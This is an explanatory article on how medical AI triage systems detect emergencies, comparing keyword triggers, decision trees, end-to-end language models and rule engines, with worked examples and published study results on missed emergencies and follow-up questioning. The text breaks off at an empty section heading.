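# How medical AI systems are designed to catch emergencies and stay within their limits

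## What medical AI systems do and how they can miss an emergency

Medical AI systems are computer programs that take in information about a person's health and return advice, a warning or a test result. Much of what they deal with is minor, but a small share of cases are emergencies such as heart attacks, strokes and severe infections, which can kill within hours. A system that mistakes one of these for something minor may do more harm than no system at all, because the reassured patient stays at home. Designers therefore build in parts that look for emergencies and parts that stop the system from doing work it cannot do safely.

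Many people now put health questions to such systems. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they use AI chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults consult AI tools about health at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. In an earlier KFF poll, people's reasons included the cost of seeing a provider and the lack of a regular one, so some of these users have no doctor who might notice a mistake.

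OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. That total includes people who want a lab result explained or a better exercise routine, so it is only an upper limit on the number deciding whether they need care. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by a volunteer panel of Americans. About one in ten was mainly about health, rising to about one in eight at around five and six in the morning, when most doctors' offices are closed.

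### Three kinds of system

Patient-facing systems deal with the patient directly. The older ones are symptom checkers, which are questionnaires that end in advice. The newer ones are assistants that run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to read and write ordinary language. Some companies sell assistants made for health, but people also ask general chatbots the same questions. In either case, the patient reads the answer alone and decides what to do.

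Checking tools work beside a clinician. They read what a doctor or nurse has recorded, such as a note, prescription or scan, and raise an alert when something looks wrong or missing. The clinician still makes the decision, which helps protect the patient, but a busy doctor may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

Autonomous tests give a result that no clinician has interpreted. A typical example is software that checks a photograph of the back of the eye for signs of diabetic eye disease. Such a test addresses one narrow question, and its result determines whether the patient is referred to a specialist.

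### Triage and its two errors

All three kinds of system can take part in triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where. Triage differs from diagnosis. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* explains that a diagnosis often depends on a physical examination or laboratory tests as well as symptoms, whereas a patient at home mainly needs to know what to do next.

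In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man tells a health assistant that he has had "heartburn" since climbing the stairs. Chest discomfort that comes on with exertion is a classic sign that the heart isn't getting enough blood, while acid reflux usually follows a meal or lying down. He may well have heartburn, but telling reflux from a heart problem takes an electrocardiogram and a blood test, which no chatbot can perform. To triage him, the assistant only needs to recognize that a heart attack is possible and that he should get emergency help now.

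The onset on the stairs is a red flag, meaning a symptom, finding or combination that signals a possible emergency. A disposition is the level of care recommended in a triage decision, which can range from calling an ambulance, through an appointment in the next few days, to self-care at home. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than needed. If the assistant suggests an antacid and the man is having a heart attack, it has under-triaged him. If it sends him to the emergency department and he turns out to have had indigestion from lunch, it has over-triaged him, at least in hindsight.

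Measuring these errors requires counting them across many patients. The table below shows 100 invented patients, ten of whom have an emergency.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System flags an emergency | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| System does not flag one | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true emergencies that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The two patients in the lower left cell are under-triaged emergencies, and the twelve in the upper right cell are over-triaged.

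Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system catches emergencies. The system in the table gives the right answer for 86 patients in 100. A system that never flagged anybody would be right for 90 but would miss every emergency. One that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and a precision of 10%. It would be useless because false alarms also cause problems.

Precision also depends on the share of patients who have an emergency, so a precision figure means little without that share. Suppose the same system, with the same error rates, serves 1,000 people of whom only ten have an emergency. It still catches eight of the ten, but it also flags about 132 people who have no emergency, so precision falls below 6%.

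When a system has more than two levels of care, under-triage can also happen in less urgent cases, such as when someone who needs an appointment this week is told that rest is enough. That error matters, but it is usually less dangerous than telling a person with a heart attack to wait. A single under-triage rate that combines the two can hide how often the more dangerous error occurs.

### From nurse protocols to language models

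The designs of medical AI systems go back to telephone triage. For decades, nurses in call centres have listened to callers' symptoms and advised them where to go, using written protocols so that the advice depends less on which nurse answers. The most widely adopted set in the United States is the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, which nurses use first to decide whether a caller needs care and then to choose between an ambulance, an emergency room, urgent care and a primary care doctor. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* reports that 95% of US nurse call centres use the protocols, which have covered more than 200 million encounters.

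Hospitals then moved such protocols onto computers. *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* describes a program called ExpertRN, which nurses at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota used for 65,705 primary care calls in 2011. The program had 140 algorithms, most of them for a single symptom such as chest pain, headache or diarrhoea. If a caller had several symptoms, the nurse started with the algorithm for the most urgent one. The software then showed a group of questions, used the answers to choose the next group, and continued until it reached a disposition. Some algorithms contained several hundred questions.

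Later systems assessed patients without a nurse. England's NHS 111 service, which assesses urgent health problems by telephone, had recently added a digital version when Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such tools in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (2019). Public clinics in Finland adopted web-based symptom checkers that do part of this assessment. *Health Care Professionals' Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage* explains that patients using one of them, Omaolo, begin by picking the questionnaire that best describes their condition.

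At the Mayo Clinic, a trained nurse judged which symptom was the most urgent, and that determined which questions followed. A patient who picks for himself has to make that judgement without the training. The man on the stairs believes he has heartburn, so given a menu, he will probably choose the heartburn questionnaire. Unless its designers included questions about the heart, every later question can work as intended and still lead him to an antacid. A nurse might also have heard that he was short of breath.

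Systems built on language models let patients describe their symptoms in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, and the model bases its next question on what they write. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Verily's Personal Health Assistant. It collects symptoms in conversation and screens for signs of an emergency and for people it does not serve. It is also designed to retrieve and summarise the patient's medical records, though the tested version took the history from form fields. After follow-up questions, it recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment, or self-care with monitoring. It lists possible conditions and gives advice on self-care, tests and when to seek more help only when it recommends one of the last two, so patients sent to immediate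 care are not shown milder explanations that might tempt them.

The newer design is less predictable. Anyone can read a branching questionnaire from end to end and check that it asks every patient with chest pain about sweating. When a language model composes its own questions, a designer can instruct it to ask about sweating and count how often it does, but can't confirm by reading a script that it always will.

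### The chain a case passes through

Whatever the technology, a case has to get through the same five questions before an emergency receives a safe answer:

1. Is the case in scope?
2. What has the system asked?
3. Is a red flag present?
4. Is it urgent enough to act on?
5. Who is told?

A failure at any one of these five links can be enough to miss an emergency. If each link works in 95 emergencies out of 100, and failures at different links are independent, the system will miss about 23 emergencies in 100 (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a vague complaint makes several links more likely to fail, and the true figure could be better or worse. A high score for one link doesn't show that the others work. For example, a test that gives the system a complete written case doesn't measure whether the system would have asked for the facts in it.

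A scope boundary is a stated and enforced limit on the patients, problems or actions a system handles. Verily's assistant, for example, is for adults only. Suppose the man types his sentence into a pharmacy's shopping assistant, whose task is to recommend remedies sold without a prescription. Heartburn is within that task, so the assistant recommends a remedy, even though the man's emergency is outside its scope. An assistant may instead correctly treat his message as a medical matter outside its limits but reply only that it cannot help with medical questions, so the man still does not know that he should call an ambulance. Autonomous tests can also miss emergencies outside their scope. A person with diabetes who has suddenly lost part of the vision in one eye may get a correct negative result for diabetic eye disease while the retina is detaching, a condition the software was not built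 to find.

A system can also miss an emergency because it hasn't asked enough questions. Suppose the man is also sweating and his left arm aches, which he puts down to carrying shopping, but he mentions neither. An assistant that answers his first message straight away has only "heartburn" and the stairs to go on. Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, reviews two studies in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, one of them a test of the ChatGPT Health assistant, and writes that the accuracy of a model's advice depends heavily on the information it receives. Ranji adds that clinicians draw diagnoses from incomplete and disordered information every day. Checking tools depend on questions someone else has asked. If the doctor's note reads "indigestion, one hour" and leaves out the stairs, a tool that reads only the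 note has no warning sign to detect.

Even when the patient has given all the relevant facts, the system still has to recognise the red flag. A simple rule that searches for the words "chest pain" will miss a man who wrote "heartburn". A language model can connect heartburn, exertion and age, but it may also accept the patient's own label and produce a sound, well-written answer about acid reflux. Red flags are hard to recognise largely because they are often combinations of common facts. Many 58-year-olds have heartburn and many people are uncomfortable after a flight of stairs, but heartburn brought on by exertion at that age can be a red flag.

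A system can recognize a possible emergency and still recommend the wrong level of care. The assistant might write that symptoms like his sometimes come from the heart, and advise him to see his doctor this week. This is under-triage, though a reader skimming the reply could count it as a success because it mentions the heart. Every system has some threshold of suspicion at which it tells the patient to get emergency care, whether a designer set it as a number or it emerged from the model's training. Here, the assistant's suspicion of a heart problem fell below that threshold.

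Escalation means passing a case to a person or service able to act on it, or telling the patient to go there. The Finnish symptom checkers can do both. They direct patients to emergency care when their answers warrant it, and they give health centre staff, usually nurses, a list of enquiries with an urgency rating for each. But the report reaches the health centre only if the patient submits it, and staff can't act on the rating until they open the list. A checking tool can likewise alert a doctor who has already sent the patient home. A general chatbot usually has no health staff to notify, so it informs only the man himself. If the advice to call an ambulance is in the fourth paragraph, below the suggestion to take antacids, he may never read it.

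## Detecting red flags: fixed rules, language models and combinations of the two

A medical AI system can look for red flags in four main ways. It can search the patient's text for alarming words, take the patient through a fixed tree of questions, have a language model judge the urgency, or use a language model only to pick out the symptoms and then apply written rules to judge the urgency. These designs fail on different patients, so the choice of design partly determines which emergencies a system will miss.

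### Keyword triggers

The simplest detector compares the patient's text with a list of words and phrases and raises a flag when it finds a match. This takes almost no computing power and always gives the same result for the same text. A clinician can also read the whole list in an afternoon.

A system that searches for keywords can flag patients who don't have the symptom. "No chest pain" contains "chest pain", and so does "what should I do if I ever get chest pain?" Many people call a seizure a fit, but a system that searches for "fits" will also flag a woman whose blood pressure cuff no longer fits. The system still misses patients who use words that aren't on the list, like the man with "heartburn".

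*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) illustrates how many false alarms keyword rules can raise, although it used clinical notes rather than patients' messages. The study looked for diarrhoea in the notes of patients with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. Flagging every note that contained a diarrhoea keyword caught 94% of the true cases, but only 28% of the flags were correct. Filtering out negated and historical mentions raised the share of correct flags only to 29% and lowered the share of true cases caught to 85%, so the filter discarded real cases and kept most of the false ones. The keywords gave the right answer 37% of the time. An LLM was right 75% of the time when it counted any documented diarrhoea, and 84% when its instructions also stated how severe the diarrhoea had to be. Most of the keyword errors evidently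 came from context that a search for "no" or "history of" misses.

### Decision trees

A clinical decision tree uses answers to fixed questions to reach a disposition. It handles negation easily because "no" is one of the allowed answers. It fails when the patient starts in the wrong tree or gives an answer that is neither yes nor no. In older systems, a nurse or the patient picks the tree. A team at the University of California, San Diego, uses language models to pick the tree and interpret the answers.

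Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe their chatbot, TriageMD, in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*. It follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide, which contain 930 yes-or-no questions in total. The patient gives their age, sex and main concern. The software converts these into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, finds the ten flowcharts whose descriptions have the most similar numbers, and has an LLM pick one.

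A second LLM component reads each of the patient's replies and records whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. If the answer isn't a clear yes or no, the chatbot asks again. A third component puts the flowchart's questions and advice into friendly language. Afterwards, a clinician can see which path the conversation took through the flowchart.

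The team tested the steps separately on simulated patients. The chatbot chose the right flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements and handled 99.10% of replies acceptably. Replies that it misread but marked as uncertain counted as acceptable, because it would then ask again instead of moving on. A patient may have to give ten replies. If errors are independent, about 9% of patients who give ten would have at least one mishandled (0.991^10 ≈ 0.91), though many of those errors wouldn't change the advice.

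Choosing the flowchart is the weaker step, and it would probably be less accurate with real patients. Language models wrote the test's opening statements from each flowchart's name and description, and the chatbot then matched the statements to the same descriptions. Statements written by Gemini and DeepSeek models tended to be more generic, and accuracy on those was only about 80%. The man with "heartburn" is unlikely to write anything that resembles the description of the chest pain flowchart.

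Choosing the wrong flowchart is sometimes harmless. A simulated 15-year-old with wheezing got the flowchart for difficulty breathing, which presumably covers the same dangers. But a 12-year-old girl who had felt discomfort in her chest for several days, and said it made her a bit anxious, got the flowchart for anxiety. Even if the chatbot then follows every step correctly, it asks the wrong questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect or recover from a wrong flowchart. It is safer when it finds no match, because it then tells the patient to seek medical care.

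Because the team tested the steps separately, the results do not show how many of the 15% with a wrong flowchart would have received advice that was not urgent enough. The team suggests also showing patients the three closest flowcharts, which included the right one 95% of the time. That would help a patient who recognises the right one, but the girl with the chest discomfort would have to choose between the anxiety and chest pain flowcharts by herself.

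### Language models that judge urgency

An end-to-end LLM takes the patient's message, instructions and often a list of danger signs, and returns an urgency level, usually with a short explanation. It doesn't need an exact match, so it can handle much of the negation and slang that a keyword list gets wrong. Designers still have to specify how it should treat unclear messages. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (*Script Gap*, 2025) wrote such instructions for a WhatsApp service that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. Their prompt tells the model to treat a question as a report of something that has happened, and to assume vaginal bleeding when a woman writes only "bleeding".

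Many of these women type Hindi or Telugu in the Latin alphabet, often mixed with English. The researchers had eight models label 3,153 real messages as emergencies, non-emergencies or lacking enough information. They scored the labels with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Latin letters lowered F1 by as much as 24 points for some combinations of model and language.

The effect on emergencies was much smaller. Four of the best models flagged, on average, 66.8% of emergencies written in the native script and 65.4% of those in Latin letters. Latin letters mostly worsened results on routine messages, which the models were about twice as likely to label as lacking information. More worryingly, the models failed to flag about a third of emergencies however people wrote them, including in English. They labelled some of these "insufficient information", which at least gives a system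 a reason to ask another question.

Single messages are also easier to judge than conversations. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models progressively more of each conversation between a triage nurse and a patient, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at each of five points. They scored agreement with the correct level by quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors are penalized more than small ones. With the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. When each model could choose the point at which to commit to a level, the best scored 0.295 on 50 conversations. Three expert clinicians each scored at least 0.887, so the conversations contained the information needed.

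To find out what the models relied on, the researchers deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' performance at every later point, but removing later exchanges changed almost nothing. The models could still find red flags in those later exchanges. When asked to list them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. If the man on the stairs opened with "heartburn", such a model might list his sweating and aching arm as red flags without changing the urgency rating it had based on heartburn.

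LLMs wrote most of these conversations, and newer models have since replaced the two named. But the scores were no better on 50 clinician-written conversations, and turning on extended reasoning did not fix the problem. The low agreement includes both over-triage and under-triage, because the models put most patients at level 2 or 3 whatever their condition.

### Naming a danger without acting on it

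The same failure appears in advice written for patients. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives two examples that clinicians had confirmed as mistakes. In one, a patient who takes medication for ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, reports occasional chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model's reply describes the symptoms as "very consistent with anxiety". It mentions the heart disease and advises emergency care if the patient develops new or severe chest pain, breathlessness, fainting or cold sweats. The clinicians objected that the patient already had chest tightness and a known heart condition, so the urgent advice should have come first and been unconditional.

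In the other example, a patient's seizures have increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model labels this a red flag and recommends that the patient contact a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The clinicians wanted same-day contact or an assessment in the emergency department.

Neither case is completely clear. In the seizure case, the clinicians would have accepted "today" but not "tomorrow". In the heart case, they treated the tightness as new, but the patient said only that it came "sometimes". In both cases, though, the model had identified the relevant fact as important, and the failure was in its advice to the patient.

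The examples come from a collection built for *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). One LLM played the patient and another the doctor, two more judged the doctor's performance, and medical experts checked 211 of the 3,390 resulting test questions. Because the collection contains only mistakes, it can't show how common they are. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer care decisions, gives a rough rate. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it.

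Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for the same gap inside a model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards in a set of 400 cases. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. When given one of each, the probe ranked the hazardous case higher about 98% of the time. They conclude that the model encodes nearly all the information it needs but fails to use it.

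That 98% is probably too high, because physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell invented text from real text would score about 83%. The practical results were also modest. With the most successful adjustment to its internal activity, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught.

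Having the model check its own answer for missing safety advice would take fewer resources, but its approval seems to be weak evidence that the answer is safe. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models write something to meet a given criterion and then judge whether it did. Models that more often judged their own writing to meet the criterion also tended to reproduce more of the clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for scores on medical exam questions. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and it disappears when different medical topics are compared within a single model.

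### Extracting symptoms for a rule engine

In the remaining design, the language model lists the symptoms in the message, and a rule engine (ordinary software that applies written if-then rules) decides whether they amount to an emergency. If a rule covers the danger, the model only has to list the symptoms to trigger the flag.

Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe a system of this kind called TRACE. They built it for Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month from Indian families on WhatsApp. TRACE marks the messages that look like emergencies, and the nurses decide what to do. It never writes to patients. TRACE replaced an end-to-end LLM that worked from a list of danger signs. The LLM raised too many false alarms, and staff could investigate its mistakes only by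 reading its explanations one message at a time.

Noora's clinicians wrote a vocabulary that maps 745 phrasings to 184 standard symptoms. "Fits" and "jhatkay" both map to seizure, and "chest mein dard", which mixes English and Hindi, maps to chest pain. They also wrote 231 rules. The 141 standalone rules need only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 are combination rules, which also need a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For instance, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever. Many rules apply to only one of eight care categories, such as routine pregnancy care or high-risk pregnancy.

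Suppose a woman in routine pregnancy care, eight months pregnant, writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha". Her message goes through these steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, translates it into English as "the baby is not moving".
2. The LLM matches this to the symptom "reduced fetal movement" and looks for context. The message gives none, but her stored profile contains her due date, which puts her in the third trimester.
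3. The rule engine applies the rules for routine pregnancy care. Reduced movement is not an emergency in the first trimester, when mothers can't normally feel the baby move. In the second and third trimesters it is.
4. A nurse sees the message marked as an emergency and can act on the mark or override it.

The team compared four versions on 427 real queries, 147 of them emergencies. All four used the same LLM and the same translations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the counts in the second column are calculated from the recall figures.

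| Version | Emergencies caught | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM with a list of danger signs | 83 | 0.565 (0.483–0.646) | 0.654 (0.586–0.724) | 0.606 |
| LLM with the written rules | 123 | 0.837 (0.776–0.891) | 0.586 (0.541–0.633) | 0.689 |
| TRACE without context from the message | 119 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.626 (0.577–0.679) | 0.706 |
| TRACE | 119 | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.620 (0.571–0.672) | 0.702 |

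The rules produced the gain in recall. An LLM with the rules in its prompt, and no split into two steps, caught 40 more emergencies than the LLM with the list but also raised about 43 more false alarms. TRACE caught four fewer emergencies than the LLM with the rules and raised about 14 fewer false alarms. The intervals overlap, so the test does not show that either is more accurate. TRACE's rule engine acts on every symptom that a rule covers, so TRACE should have caught more emergencies if the LLM had often named a danger and then failed to act on it. It did not catch more on these short messages, so the original system mostly lacked a clear statement of when to act.

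Part of the gain is also specific to Noora. Its clinical protocol defines what counts as an emergency, and the rules encode that protocol. The test therefore scored the LLM with the list against a standard it had not been given, and clinicians elsewhere might agree with some of its answers. The two clinicians who labelled the queries agreed on only 83% of them, and the senior clinician's label was used for the rest.

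By that standard, TRACE still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies, or about one in five, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 26%. It missed about 13 of 54 in routine pregnancy care and 3 of 32 in high-risk pregnancies, but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

The split into two steps does make mistakes easier to trace, because staff can see whether the translation, the list of symptoms, the patient's context or a rule was at fault. Noora accepts a higher cost for this, about one and a half times as much per query as the LLM with the rules. One message that TRACE missed during development read "Pregnant woman's blood pressure has increased, BP is 167". A reading that high in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can cause seizures and strokes. The LLM recorded both severe hypertension and the pregnancy. But the rule for severe hypertension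 covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and this patient was enrolled under general health, so no rule applied. Clinicians fixed this by extending the rule to all pregnancies.

An end-to-end model might well have caught this case, since it would not have needed the right enrolment category. A rule engine has no fallback when a rule is too narrow, so it will miss every similar patient until someone corrects the rule. Gaps in the vocabulary cause the same problem. Another woman wrote that her operation date had passed and that she had completed nine months. The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so the LLM extracted no symptom for the rule engine to check.

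The LLM caused a different error when someone asked what should be done in the fifth month of pregnancy "if there is swelling on the baby's lungs". It extracted "breathing difficulty" as though the mother had reported it, and the rule for breathlessness raised a false alarm. Jagga and colleagues propose making the LLM extract only symptoms that the patient reports. But worried people often phrase a real symptom as a question, so a strict version of this fix could replace some false alarms with missed emergencies. The prompt that Khullar and colleagues used does the opposite for such messages.

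Negation can cause errors at this step too. *NSIDDx* (2026), which combines LLM extraction with formal reasoning for diagnosis, reports 26 cases in which a symptom the patient had explicitly denied entered the reasoning as present. A rule engine can't correct such an error because it doesn't receive the original message.

TRACE went into use in June 2026. It has since triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, and clinicians have added 48 rules. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before.

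The false alarm figure is hard to reconcile with the test, in which clinicians judged 38% of TRACE's flags to be wrong. Emergencies also seem rarer in live use than in the test, where TRACE flagged about 45% of queries, and rarer emergencies should lower precision. The new rules may have helped a little, but nurses probably let many false alarms pass without marking them. Jagga and colleagues call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal, because nurses work under time pressure and do not always follow the protocol.

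Nurse reports are even less reliable as a count of missed emergencies. A missed emergency has no mark prompting the nurse to check it, as a false alarm does, so it is reported only if she notices the danger herself and takes the time to report it. On the test queries, the old system missed 64 emergencies and TRACE missed 28. If nurse reports were a reliable count, reports of missed emergencies should have fallen steeply with TRACE, but the paper reports only that they did not rise. If TRACE catches 81% of emergencies in live use, as it did in the test, it has already missed roughly 4,000 to 5,500.

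## Asking for the warning sign the patient has not mentioned

A detector can work only on the facts it receives. Suppose the 58-year-old man with "heartburn" doesn't mention the stairs, the sweating or the aching arm, and asks only what he can take for it. No keyword list, rule engine or language model can find a red flag in that message, because it doesn't contain one. The assistant could answer his question and tell him to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to his arm. Asking him about other symptoms would be safer, because a conditional warning leaves him to decide for himself whether the shopping explains the ache.

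### What people leave out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could point to.

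The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

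| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

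Missing facts explain only part of this. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of their answers to the full scenarios but only 69% of their chats. Better questions might recover some of those 26 points. They would not have prevented the remaining drop, from 69% to 34.5% or less, because it happened after the model had named the condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. These participants had every fact written in front of them. A real patient has more reason to be thorough, but has no list to copy from and may not know that an aching arm is worth mentioning.

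Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as opposite advice in response to very similar messages, but only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, the classic sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began. Even without that answer, the symptoms were alarming, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

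The trial ran between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Current models would probably choose the level of care better when given a full scenario, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether these models would also do better with real users.

### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

A system that looks for missing facts needs some questions it always asks, a way to choose further questions, and a rule for when to stop asking.

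The system asks fixed screening questions first. It might ask everyone with discomfort in the chest or upper belly, whatever they call it, whether they are short of breath, sweating or faint, and whether the discomfort spreads to an arm, the jaw or the back. Ordinary software can ensure the patient sees every question on the list, even if a language model writes the rest of the conversation. A man who is sure he has heartburn may honestly answer no to "Do you have chest pain?", so it is better to ask about any pressure, tightness or burning.

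If the answers reveal nothing, the system should choose its next questions based on which explanations are most dangerous. A system looking for the most likely cause of heartburn, acid reflux, might ask about spicy food and lying down. To rule out a heart attack, it would do better to ask what the man was doing when the discomfort began.

A yes and a no should have different effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people report heartburn and ten of them are having a heart attack. When the system asks whether the discomfort began during exertion, six of the ten say yes, and so do 40 of the other 990. A yes raises the chance of a heart attack from 1% to 13% (6 of 46), which is more than enough reason to get help. A no lowers it only to 0.4% (4 of 954), and four people in that group are still having a heart attack. A second question about sweating and breathlessness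 might find three of them, but it would also cause another 50 false alarms.

So the system should end the interview as soon as one answer is alarming enough, and otherwise ask about the next danger. Hospital triage already works like this. Under the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which most US emergency departments use, the nurse first considers whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. If so, the patient is at level 1 and the assessment is over. If not, the nurse considers whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is confused or in severe pain, any of which means level 2. If none of these applies, the nurse then estimates how many kinds of test and treatment the patient will need.

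*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that always picks the single most informative question can do worse than one that plans ahead, because sometimes no single answer is decisive. When a red flag is a combination, such as the man's age and the stairs, a system that judges each question separately may never ask both of the questions needed to detect it.

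Without any questions, the man gets an antacid. When the assistant asks the fixed questions, he says that he is a bit sweaty and that his arm aches from carrying the shopping. Sweating and an aching arm in a 58-year-old with chest discomfort are enough for the assistant to stop asking questions and tell him to call an ambulance, without working out whether the shopping caused the ache. If he had said no to everything, it would have asked what he was doing when the discomfort began, and he would have mentioned the stairs. If he had skipped a question, the assistant should have recorded the answer as unknown, because recording it as a no would again hide the danger.

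### Interviewing patients or letting them lead

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, compared interviewing with ordinary chat on a large scale, though they measured diagnosis and not urgency. From June 2025 to April 2026, these Google researchers offered a symptom chatbot to US users of the Fitbit app. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions:

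- One version let the user lead, much as a general chatbot does.
- Two versions worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask about any symptom, such as when it began and what makes it better or worse. One of them had a fixed list and the other could skip irrelevant questions.
- Two versions chose their own questions. One of them gave its best guesses after every reply and the other only at the end.

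Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician. For 517 of these, doctors checked whether that diagnosis was among the five the chatbot had listed. The versions that asked standard questions had listed it in 77.5% of cases, and those that chose their own questions had listed it in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

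Some of that advantage may come from the scoring. The interviewing versions were instructed to list five diagnoses, while the user-led version was asked only for a list of possible conditions, and some user-led chats ended without one. Still, each interviewing version beat the user-led version, and it is plausible that asking questions helped. In one conversation that doctors rated poorly, a participant wrote only "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with a list of questions, and the participant answered "Headache". The interviewing versions were instructed to ask at most two questions at a time, which makes it harder to skip one.

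An interview that works well for diagnosis can still miss an emergency, as the instructions for SymptomAI show. The version with a fixed list of questions doesn't ask about accompanying symptoms, so the man with heartburn might never mention that he was sweating. The more flexible version does ask about them, but its instructions forbid asking how severe the main complaint is or what it feels like if that complaint is on a long list that includes heartburn and indigestion. If the man called his discomfort heartburn, he would not be asked the question that might distinguish burning from pressure. Both versions would ask what makes the discomfort worse, which could lead him to mention the stairs.

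The interviewing versions also give their advice on urgent care last, after the five diagnoses. If a participant has answered nothing after six turns, three of these versions are instructed to say that they can't list any conditions, and the scripted reply contains no advice about getting help. These choices would be dangerous in a triage service, but SymptomAI was a research prototype, and its participants had agreed that it was not medical care.

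SymptomAI also listed the right diagnosis more often than doctors who read the same conversations, and its lead was largest when the doctors were least confident. One explanation Breda and colleagues offer is that the model has learned which illnesses are most probable for a given set of symptoms. That knowledge helps with everyday illness when information is scarce, but it helps much less in the rare case where ordinary-looking symptoms come from an unusual illness.

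### When the answers do not change the urgency

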